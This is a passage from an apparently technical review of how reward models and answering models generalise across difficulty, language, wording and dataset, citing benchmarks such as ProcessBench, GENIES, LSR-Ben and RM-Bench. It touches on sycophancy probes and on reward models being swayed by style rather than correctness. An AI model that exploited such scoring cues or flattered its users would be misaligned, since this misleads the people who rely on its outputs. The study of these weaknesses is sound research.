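
Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied answerers, which are models trained to answer questions instead of judging answers. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none, and calculated

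share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Hase and colleagues measured the share of the accuracy gain from training on hard examples that models also get from training on easy ones. If accuracy is 50% without training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, the share is 80%. The share was usually between 70% and 100% on datasets of science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge. The models needed only about ten examples in the prompt, or 160 for training, and Hase and colleagues infer that easy examples draw out knowledge the models already have. On college-level test questions, the share fell from 74% to 57% when they replaced 8th-grade training questions with 3rd-grade ones.

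Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They suspected that human ratings, which much of the earlier work had used, did not reflect what language models find difficult. They estimated difficulty from models' results instead, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Their version assumes that

P(correct answer) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

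This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question in place of two responses. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance with a question of difficulty 3. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. If every model answers every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models get them wrong.

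The answers came from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets. The datasets covered school science, school mathematics, competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and two collections of reasoning tasks. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty and split it into ten equal bins. To check the order, they tested newer Qwen3 models whose answers had not been used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy fell as the bins became harder.

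They then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each trained model on the other nine bins and compared it with the same model before training. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On the exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins, but its accuracy dropped quickly from the middle of the range onwards. When the difference in difficulty was large, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions could make a model worse at easy ones.

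Transfer also varied by dataset. On school science, training on any one bin barely changed accuracy on the others. On school mathematics, Qwen models transferred moderately well, but Llama models mostly did not.

Human measures of difficulty agreed poorly with the estimates. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the estimates at 0.49 in school mathematics but −0.08 in competition mathematics. Questions that people consider hard may therefore include many that are easy for language models, which would make transfer to hard questions look better than it is.

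The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. If hard training adds 2 points and easy training adds 1.8, easy training recovers 90% of the gain by Hase and colleagues' measure but shows almost no benefit in Kordi and colleagues' comparison. The bins were also small, with about 132 questions each in the competition mathematics dataset (1,324 in total) and about 76 each in the smallest dataset. The hardest bins may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since even very capable models would appear to fail them.

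### Does this apply to reward models?

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Sun, Yu and colleagues, but trained models that answer problems, not reward models. Sun, Yu and colleagues had concluded that reward models generalise from easy to hard problems better than answering models do.

Reward models also have a different starting point from the answerers in Kordi and colleagues' experiments, which could already answer many of the questions. Training therefore had limited room to improve those answerers and could easily make them worse. A reward model starts with an untrained scoring layer, so it can learn a great deal, even from easy examples, about how to use the information already in the language model.

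The results may be compatible. MATH levels reflect difficulty for language models, since Sun, Yu and colleagues' first policy solved 28.2% of problems at levels 1 to 3 and 12.2% at levels 4 and 5. But these are two broad, neighbouring groups, and Kordi and colleagues found that transfer works best between neighbouring groups. Their results give more reason to doubt that a reward model trained on level 1 would work on research mathematics.

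How well a model judges solutions also depends partly on how well it can solve problems itself. Liu and colleagues tested ten language models on both tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.1% at solving competition mathematics and coding problems and judged 60.0% of mathematical solutions correctly, while o3 scored 85.4% at solving and 86.9% at judging. GPT-4o was an exception. It scored only 18.0% at solving but 75.3% at judging, so a model can judge solutions to many problems that it can't solve. This suggests that limits on a model's ability to solve problems would also affect reward models, though less severely.

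### Step scoring on harder mathematics

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested step scoring on four sets of problems of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first wrong step in each or recorded that there was none.

A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must find the first wrong step, and its accuracy on faultless ones, where it must accept every step, so a model that accepts everything scores 0.

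| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| o1-mini, only prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

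The first three rows show existing process reward models, whose scores fall sharply on olympiad problems. Longer solutions explain a little of this drop. A model that judged each step correctly 95% of the time would accept 77% of faultless GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 68% of faultless Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4. For the Skywork model, Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off between right and wrong steps that worked best on GSM8K, and this cut-off may not have suited the harder sets. The other two models needed no cut-off, but their scores also fell sharply.

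The model trained on PRM800K generalised far better, although its training solutions all came from MATH problems. It scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench, compared with 14.2 for the same language model without this training, which is good evidence of easy-to-hard transfer. Zheng and colleagues attribute its advantage over the other process reward models mainly to human labels. The number of examples also matters. According to *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), this model had 264,000 training examples, and a later Qwen model improved further with 1.8 million.

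*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports another positive result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on MATH, beat Skywork's model of the same size on both olympiad sets. However, Skywork's model scored only about 19 on each, so it was not a strong baseline.

Unfamiliar response styles could also lower these scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats unfamiliar styles and harder questions as separate problems, and a low score on olympiad problems doesn't show which one caused it.

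### Step scoring in science and logic

Process reward models were first developed for mathematics, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, and most of their training data still comes from there. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, using the same scoring method as ProcessBench. The models tested included those that Sun, Yu and colleagues had trained on easy mathematics.

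| Model | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B, trained on PRM800K steps | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| Llemma 7B, trained on steps and outcomes | 45.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B), trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, only prompted | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, only prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 |

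The combination of step and outcome labels that worked best for Sun, Yu and colleagues gave the worst result outside mathematics, scoring only 1.9 on inductive reasoning. The figures for the Llemma models are uncertain because the researchers set the cut-off for each subject using just 40 solutions.

The new test is also harder. Its solutions average 13.7 steps, about twice as many as in ProcessBench, and even the prompted models lost about 20 to 24 points. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B lost 41. It had nearly matched DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics but was 18 points behind it on science and logic. Much of its skill was therefore specific to mathematics.

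### When easy tasks are enough

Training on easy tasks can be enough when the hard ones require the same checking skill, but learning to check algebra doesn't teach a model facts about biology. In *LSR-Ben*, the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 32.5 in chemistry, where nearly half the errors were miscalculations, while VersaPRM, a model of similar size, scored 22.4. In biology, where the most common errors were false claims about the subject, the Qwen model scored 22.9 and VersaPRM scored 44.3. Across all subjects, the four best process reward models missed 67% of errors of knowledge and 51% of errors of logic.

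How well a reward model generalises can also vary within mathematics. Sun, Yu and colleagues' reward models generalised best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

The base model also needs to have most of the skill already. Training on labelled steps from MATH more than tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on both olympiad sets, but it is unlikely to have taught the model olympiad mathematics. The model probably knew much of the mathematics already and learned to use it for judging. Hase and colleagues give the same explanation for models that answer questions. Llemma, an older model, averaged 41.9 on ProcessBench after training on PRM800K, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen model, though part of that difference may be because Llemma was trained only on levels 1 to 3.

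A reward model can draw on more of this knowledge if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In one comparison collected by Liu and colleagues, reasoning first raised best-of-n accuracy from about 91% to 93.4% on familiar GSM8K problems, and from about 39% to 44.6% on unfamiliar MATH problems.

Finally, the errors on hard tasks need to resemble those on easy ones, and Zheng and colleagues found that they often don't. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A reward model trained on GSM8K can therefore learn to treat a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning and rarely be wrong. On Omni-MATH, this shortcut would fail for about half of the solutions with correct answers. Automatic step labels also become less reliable on harder problems, because faulty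 steps more often appear in solutions that reach the right answer.

Training on a wider range of errors may help. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained one model to write faulty reasoning that a process reward model would accept, while the reward model learned to detect it. Using this reward model improved accuracy by 5.3 points on out-of-distribution tasks. But the errors one model learns to write to fool another may still differ from those that matter on the hard tasks.

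To find out whether the errors are similar, someone has to mark at least a sample of hard solutions. In the ProcessBench study, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the annotators couldn't agree. They would have no reference solution to provide for an unsolved problem.

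## Experiments that change the language, wording, dataset or subject

Researchers have also tested reward models on inputs that differ from the training data in language, wording, subject or the whole dataset, without trying to make the task harder. These experiments are easiest to interpret when only one thing changes and the correct label stays the same. Translation comes close to this, because a good translation preserves the meaning of both responses, so the better one should still be better.

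### Translated prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared, taken from the same collection as the model's training data. The prompt is the text to summarise, and the responses are the two summaries. The researchers then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and retested the model. The table gives averages over the three languages.

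| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted pairs into ten bands by the reward model's confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more pairs. A band with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a difference of 20 points.

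The reward model's accuracy was originally 22.3 points above guessing. Translating the prompts removed about 9% of that advantage, and translating the responses removed about 30%. Accuracy did not recover when both were in French, so the mismatch between a French response and an English prompt does not fully explain the drop.

The reward model's high accuracy on translated prompts is not necessarily a good sign, because its scores may have depended little on the prompts. This was true of the reward models in Mao and colleagues' experiments, which kept much the same score differences when the prompts were swapped. LeVine and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a second test, where they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they had expected, even when the prompts had become completely random.

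In the second test, a 25% rate of disturbance turned "whether this relationship can be fixed or not" into "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". When the researchers disturbed the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they disturbed the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on ordinary English pairs. Translated responses gave results similar to a disturbance rate of about 15%, which is within the overconfident range. A developer who used low confidence as a warning sign would catch gibberish but miss many responses that were only somewhat unfamiliar.

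The good calibration on gibberish is weak evidence that the reward model handles unfamiliar text well. LeVine and colleagues point out that the original labels may not apply to heavily altered text. If neither response is better any more, a reward model that is 50% confident and 50% accurate is perfectly calibrated.

They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the raw scores, using

energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

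where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Energy is high when both scores are low. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, this measure told them apart 73% of the time, compared with 63% for translated prompts and 50% for guessing. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores, so nothing guarantees that the measure will work as well for another reward model.

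All these results come from one dataset and one small model, DeBERTa-v3-large, which has less than half a billion parameters. Translation errors may also explain some of the extra loss from translating responses rather than prompts. If the translator fixes the awkward sentence that made one summary worse, the original label no longer applies, but the reward model is still scored against it. A bad translation of the prompt leaves the difference between the two summaries intact.

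### Strong transfer between distant subjects

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested many more kinds of change. They assembled 69 combinations of a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. They trained their main reward model, based on Meta's LLaMA-30B, on only a few hundred pairs at a time.

A low score on the target could mean that the training did not transfer, or that the language model lacked the ability in the first place. A model that had seen hardly any Spanish would judge Spanish answers badly whatever its reward training. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues calculated

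elicitation = (target accuracy after training on the source) / (target accuracy after training on the target)

Where the target contained a cue that gave away the answer, the denominator was measured on a version without the cue. Elicitation is not adjusted for guessing. If training on the target would give 100% accuracy, a coin flip has an elicitation of 50%, so an elicitation of 75% is only halfway between guessing and full transfer.

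Some of the changes between training and test data looked extreme. A reward model trained on Python programming reached 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation on questions about US history. One trained on normal Python reached 96% elicitation on Python with altered syntax. Training on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, gave 75% elicitation on much harder ones.

These results suggest that the reward models had learned something general, such as how well a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues checked this with "probing" datasets, in which the response that follows the instruction differs from the one a reader of internet text would expect. For example, a prompt might ask for the name of an animal that barks, forbid capital letters, and mention that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The table shows how reward models trained on the same kinds of source data did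 on several of these datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Raven's matrices | Questions with a tempting but wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% |
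| Raven's matrices | A test of sycophancy | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The last column shows that the same language model could learn these distinctions. Reward models trained on programming did well on history but scored below chance when the prompt asked for a wrong answer. The sycophancy result shows that the reward models did not always fail.

Most of the GENIES datasets pair a clearly good response with a clearly bad one, so these reward models trained on pairs with a large gap in quality and then failed on other pairs with a large gap. A large gap at test time helps only if the reward model measures what makes one response better than the other.

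### How the wrong feature can transfer

Suppose the response that sounds more like ordinary internet text is the right one in 85% of history pairs, but in only 20% of pairs where the prompt asks for a wrong answer. A reward model that scores only how ordinary a response sounds will get 85% on history and 20% on the other set. A reward model that judges instruction-following with 85% accuracy will get 85% on both. The history test can't distinguish between these models because the cue still works on history, even though the subject seems far from programming to us.

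Clymer and colleagues looked for such a cue by comparing the reward models with a rule that involves no reward training. The rule picks the response to which the pretrained language model assigns the higher average log probability per token. Across the 69 shifts, the reward models tended to do well where the rule did well (a correlation of 0.7). They agreed with the rule on 70% of test pairs, slightly more often than they picked the correct response (66% on average).

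Reward models' preference for probable text is not built in, because the scoring layer starts with random weights and is as likely to favour improbable text before training. The models may have learned to favour probable text as a shortcut, since doing so gave the right answer on 78% of source pairs in the extreme shifts. If so, they should have relied on this rule more when it worked better in the source data, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (a correlation of 0.2). A learned shortcut should also have led the models to favour improbable text when the rule was usually wrong in the source data. When the researchers trained models on such data, the link between the models' preferences and the text's probability disappeared but did not reverse.

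Clymer and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up features that are common in pretraining data, such as the manner of a helpful or agreeable person, because those features are more prominent to begin with. They regard their evidence for this as weak. The explanation resembles Hermann and colleagues' finding about availability.

Increasing model size from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters improved transfer on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. The larger reward models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the probability rule.

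Adding a few examples from the target often helped. For most of the shifts the researchers tried, replacing about six of the 650 training examples with target examples completely changed the results. An exception was the length experiment, in which the better response was always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. The reward model still misjudged the target data even when 10% of its training examples came from it. The training loss still fell almost to zero, so the model may have memorised those examples and kept the shortcut, as Puli and colleagues' classifier did.

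Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, selecting them partly because models failed on them. Their results imply that the standard reward model did no better than random choice on five of the 15. In one of those five, the training pairs contrasted poor responses with even worse ones, and the test pairs contained better responses. The reward model scored well below chance, and the probability rule did even worse.

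In-distribution accuracy was also a poor guide to which training method to use. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the standard method, which updates a small set of added weights, averaged 94%. A simpler method, which finds the average difference between the model's internal activations on good and bad responses and scores new responses along that direction, averaged 86%. On the benchmark, the simpler method improved more on the probability rule. Its gain was 12% of the accuracy that training on the target would give, compared with 4% for the standard method. The largest possible gain for either was about 48%.

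About half of the datasets mix existing text with text from ChatGPT, and in most of those ChatGPT wrote only the rejected responses. A reward model could therefore have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, which would carry over between subjects and inflate the transfer scores. The labels seem mostly sound. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset where the task was to pick the Reddit comment that had received more votes. To save memory, the researchers stored the model's weights at reduced precision, which they think lowered accuracy by about 5%.

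### Explicit and implicit reward models

Changing the subject usually changes the vocabulary too, so it is hard to tell which change affects a reward model's scores. Comparing two types of reward model helps separate the two effects.

The reward models described so far are explicit, meaning that a scoring layer turns the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. An implicit reward model is a policy trained by DPO and has no scoring layer. Its score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before training. The data-selection studies used this implicit reward to measure gaps.

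Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did so in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training collections: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (a set of human votes on chatbot conversations). They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own collection and on five other collections.

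Explicit and implicit reward models both averaged about 77% accuracy on the collections they were trained on. On the other collections, explicit models averaged 66.3% and implicit ones 63.5%, and the explicit model scored higher in more than 90% of the comparisons. The type that did better in-distribution sometimes did worse on the other collections. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model scored 75.3% on held-out pairs and the explicit model 71.7%, but on the other collections the implicit model scored 66.3% and the explicit model 68.3%.

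Switching to another dataset changes the prompts, the responses and the labellers all at once, so Lin, Seto and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same group of labellers. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 compared using UltraFeedback's original procedure. Explicit models did better in both tests. However, the first test changed more than the prompts, because summaries of news articles also differ from summaries of Reddit posts.

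Explicit models did not always do better. With Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model was about a point better on two of the five other datasets.

### Why implicit reward models follow the wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how a training step on one pair changes the scores of other responses. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that training changes only the last layer and leaves the internal representations fixed.

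In an explicit model, one small step on a training pair changes the score of a new response by

learning rate × s × [h(new) · h(chosen) − h(new) · h(rejected)]

Here h is the internal representation, a list of numbers, and s is the saturation factor, 1 − P(chosen preferred). The dot products measure how similar the representations are. The new response's reward rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so the reward for a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too, even though its wording differs.

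In an implicit model, the change is a sum with one term for every combination of a token in the new response and a token in a training response. Each term that involves the chosen response has the form

ρ × (similarity of the text before the two tokens)

and terms for the rejected response are subtracted. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens:

- If the two tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and similar contexts raise the new response's score, as in an explicit model.
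- If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, and similar contexts then lower the score. This is most likely when each token would have been a plausible choice in the other's place.

Synonyms can often fill the same place in a sentence. Training an implicit model to favour "yes" can therefore lower its score for "certainly", because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1.

For example, suppose a policy that gives one-word responses starts with the probabilities below, and training on pairs in which "yes" is preferred to "no" multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by about 55.

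| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit score / β |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.30 | 0.834 | 1.02 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.015 | −2.98 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.075 | −0.98 |
| nope | 0.20 | 0.075 | −0.98 |

Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues and however good the representations are. Training adjusts the last layer's weights only for tokens in the training pairs, so all other tokens lose probability in the same proportion and their scores fall equally. If "certainly" and "nope" are both missing from the training pairs, they tie, even though "certainly" means nearly the same as "yes". Under the same conditions, an explicit reward model approaches the maximum-margin solution for its representations, so it will rank "certainly"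 above "nope" if that solution does.

With longer responses, an implicit model can rank the wrong response higher rather than score the two equally. The researchers trained both types on 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four fixed phrasings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". They then tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". Both types ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On the paraphrases, explicit models were right 100% of the time and implicit models about 2%, because the implicit models almost always ranked the disagreeing response higher. In this experiment the researchers trained the whole model, so the effect does not depend on fixed representations.

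This is an extreme case of easy training data. Each side had four phrasings, so a reward model could fit every pair by recognising the phrases, and the in-distribution test reused them.

### Wording against subject

Razin and colleagues then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. They used either UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions.

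| Test data | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Same subject, different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For the models trained on chat, the change of wording was well controlled, because GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish while the prompts and labels stayed the same. For the models trained on maths, the researchers used a different collection of problems, so more than the wording changed. Some of the implicit models' fall in accuracy from 97.2% to 51.5% could therefore be due to the new problems or a different style of solution, although the explicit models' accuracy did not fall under the same changes.

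Explicit models also do worse after rewording. Those trained on chat lost almost 9 points, slightly more than LeVine and colleagues' small reward model lost when its responses were translated. A drop of that size is therefore not unique to their model.

When the subject changed, the advantage of explicit models disappeared. After training on chat, implicit models were 10 points better than explicit ones at judging mathematics and code. After training on maths, both types were close to chance on other subjects. Razin and colleagues explain why explicit models should have no special advantage here, but leave open why implicit ones should be so far ahead.

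The finding may not be general, because which type of model does better on a new subject seems to depend on the training data as well. When Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning section, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7%. When they trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit model scored higher, with 73.6% against 62.0%.

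The two studies also differ on familiar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues' implicit models scored between 75% and 82% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues' averaged 65%. Lin, Seto and colleagues had tuned their training settings on UltraFeedback, although Razin and colleagues report that changing theirs did not alter the pattern. The size of the gap between the two types is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that implicit models perform worse on new responses to familiar prompts.

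Some researchers had proposed a different explanation, that an implicit reward model is also a policy and so may have to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it failed to produce any valid routes.

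This is possible because the implicit score depends only on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the probability of each correct route from one in a billion to one in ten million, each one's score rises by β × log 100, but the policy will still almost never write a correct route.

These results also affect how to interpret the conflicting studies of small-gap pairs. Both Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used implicit rewards to decide which pairs were hard. If implicit rewards depend heavily on wording, some of those pairs may have counted as hard because of unusual phrasing rather than because the responses were close in quality.

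### From one dataset to another

The changes that reward models encounter in deployment are rarely as simple as a translation. Le and colleagues studied shifts from one preference dataset to another when the training labels are also imperfect. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

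The researchers divided each source collection in half. They trained a weak teacher model on the original labels in one half, then used it to label the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that response A is better. They trained a strong student model to match those probabilities. The student had 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 1 billion in the Llama experiments and 1.7 billion in the Qwen experiments. The researchers tested the models on the source collection and on other collections of the same broad type, helpfulness or harmlessness, that were not used in training.

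They measured success with three quantities:

- source gain = student's accuracy on the source − teacher's accuracy on the source
- target gain = student's accuracy on the target − teacher's accuracy on the target
- net transfer = target gain − any accuracy that the student lost relative to the teacher on the source

Earlier work on weak-to-strong training usually reported the share of the gap recovered, which is the source gain divided by the difference between the teacher and a strong model trained on the original labels. This share isn't meaningful when the difference is tiny. In one Qwen experiment, the difference was 0.08 points and the student beat its teacher by 1.23 points, so the share recovered was 1,537%.

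Gains on the source data did not reliably predict gains on the target data. The table gives examples. In plain training, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Confidence-based training adds a bonus for confident predictions.

| Student and method | Source | Source gain | Target | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | RAIL | 0.00 |
| Llama, plain | UltraFeedback | +1.74 | Anthropic Helpful | +0.60 |
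| Llama, plain | UltraFeedback | +1.74 | HelpSteer3 | +5.79 |
| Qwen, confidence-based | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.39 |
| Llama, confidence-based | HelpSteer3 | −2.12 | Anthropic Helpful | +8.06 |

The second and third rows describe the same student, whose improvement carried over to one collection but hardly at all to another. In the last row, the student did worse than its teacher on the source but far better on the target, so a developer who looked only at the source would have rejected it.

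Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Repeated runs typically varied by up to 0.8 points, and the loss of 0.39 amounts to nine pairs out of 2,298. The zero on RAIL is also weak evidence of poor generalisation, because the teacher already scored 88.5% there and a strong model trained on RAIL's own labels reached only 91.1%, which left little room for improvement. The weak transfer from UltraFeedback to Anthropic Helpful is harder to dismiss, because the teacher scored 62.1% there, more than 10 points below a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels.

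Training on the wrong source hurt the students more than the teacher's mistakes did. Le and colleagues compared each student with a strong model trained on the target's original labels. With plain training, the students were on average 6.37 points behind. Of that gap, 5.22 points came from using the wrong source, which also affects models trained on the original labels, and 1.15 came from the teacher's labels. On the source itself, the students were only about 1 point behind.

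Some cases were worse than the average. When tested on the unfamiliar Anthropic Helpful collection, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 lost 6.6 points because of the teacher's imperfect labels, on top of the 11.7 lost by using the wrong source. When tested on HelpSteer3 itself, it lost only 3.6 points because of the labels.

Le and colleagues can't isolate the cause of the loss, but they suspect that training on one source shifts the model's internal representations towards features specific to that source. Penalising this drift improved transfer in most of their comparisons. However, the students that drifted least did not transfer best, and with the penalty, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

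## Audits of existing reward models on harder and less familiar cases

An audit tests finished reward models, mostly ones that other people trained and released, on new cases. Auditors don't control the training data and often don't know exactly what it contained. They can test dozens of models, including ones that developers rely on, but they can't change one property of the training pairs and measure the effect.

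Most of these audits respond to *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It covers chat, reasoning and safety with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response, and by early 2025 the top models scored 95% or more. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that, to save money, the builders of such benchmarks often had a strong language model write the better response and a weak one write the worse response. A reward model can then pick the better response by recognising the strong model's style, so the test consists partly of cue-aligned pairs.

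### The same answers in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues had one model, GPT-4o, write most of the right and wrong responses for RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts. For chat prompts, they had it insert a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had a right one and a wrong one, which they verified with answer keys and unit tests. For safety prompts, they paired a refusal with a response that complied, and used an uncensored Llama model to write the harmful responses.

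Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). Every version of the right response is compared with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
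| **Right: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style is a cue to the right response in the Easy split, uninformative in the Normal split and a cue to the wrong response in the Hard split. Random guessing would score 50% on each. Because the underlying answers are the same in all three splits, a difference between Easy and Hard accuracy comes mainly from style.

One prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

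So the factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. If the clause raised the correct answer's score by the same amount, that answer would score 4.67. The correct answer would then beat the incorrect one by 0.20 in the Easy comparison and by 0.01 in the Normal one, but lose by 0.18 in the Hard one. Getting the physics right would shift each margin by only 0.01.

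The table gives some of the original 2024 scores and later scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced reward models built on several base models.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best average in 2024) | 70.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
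| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
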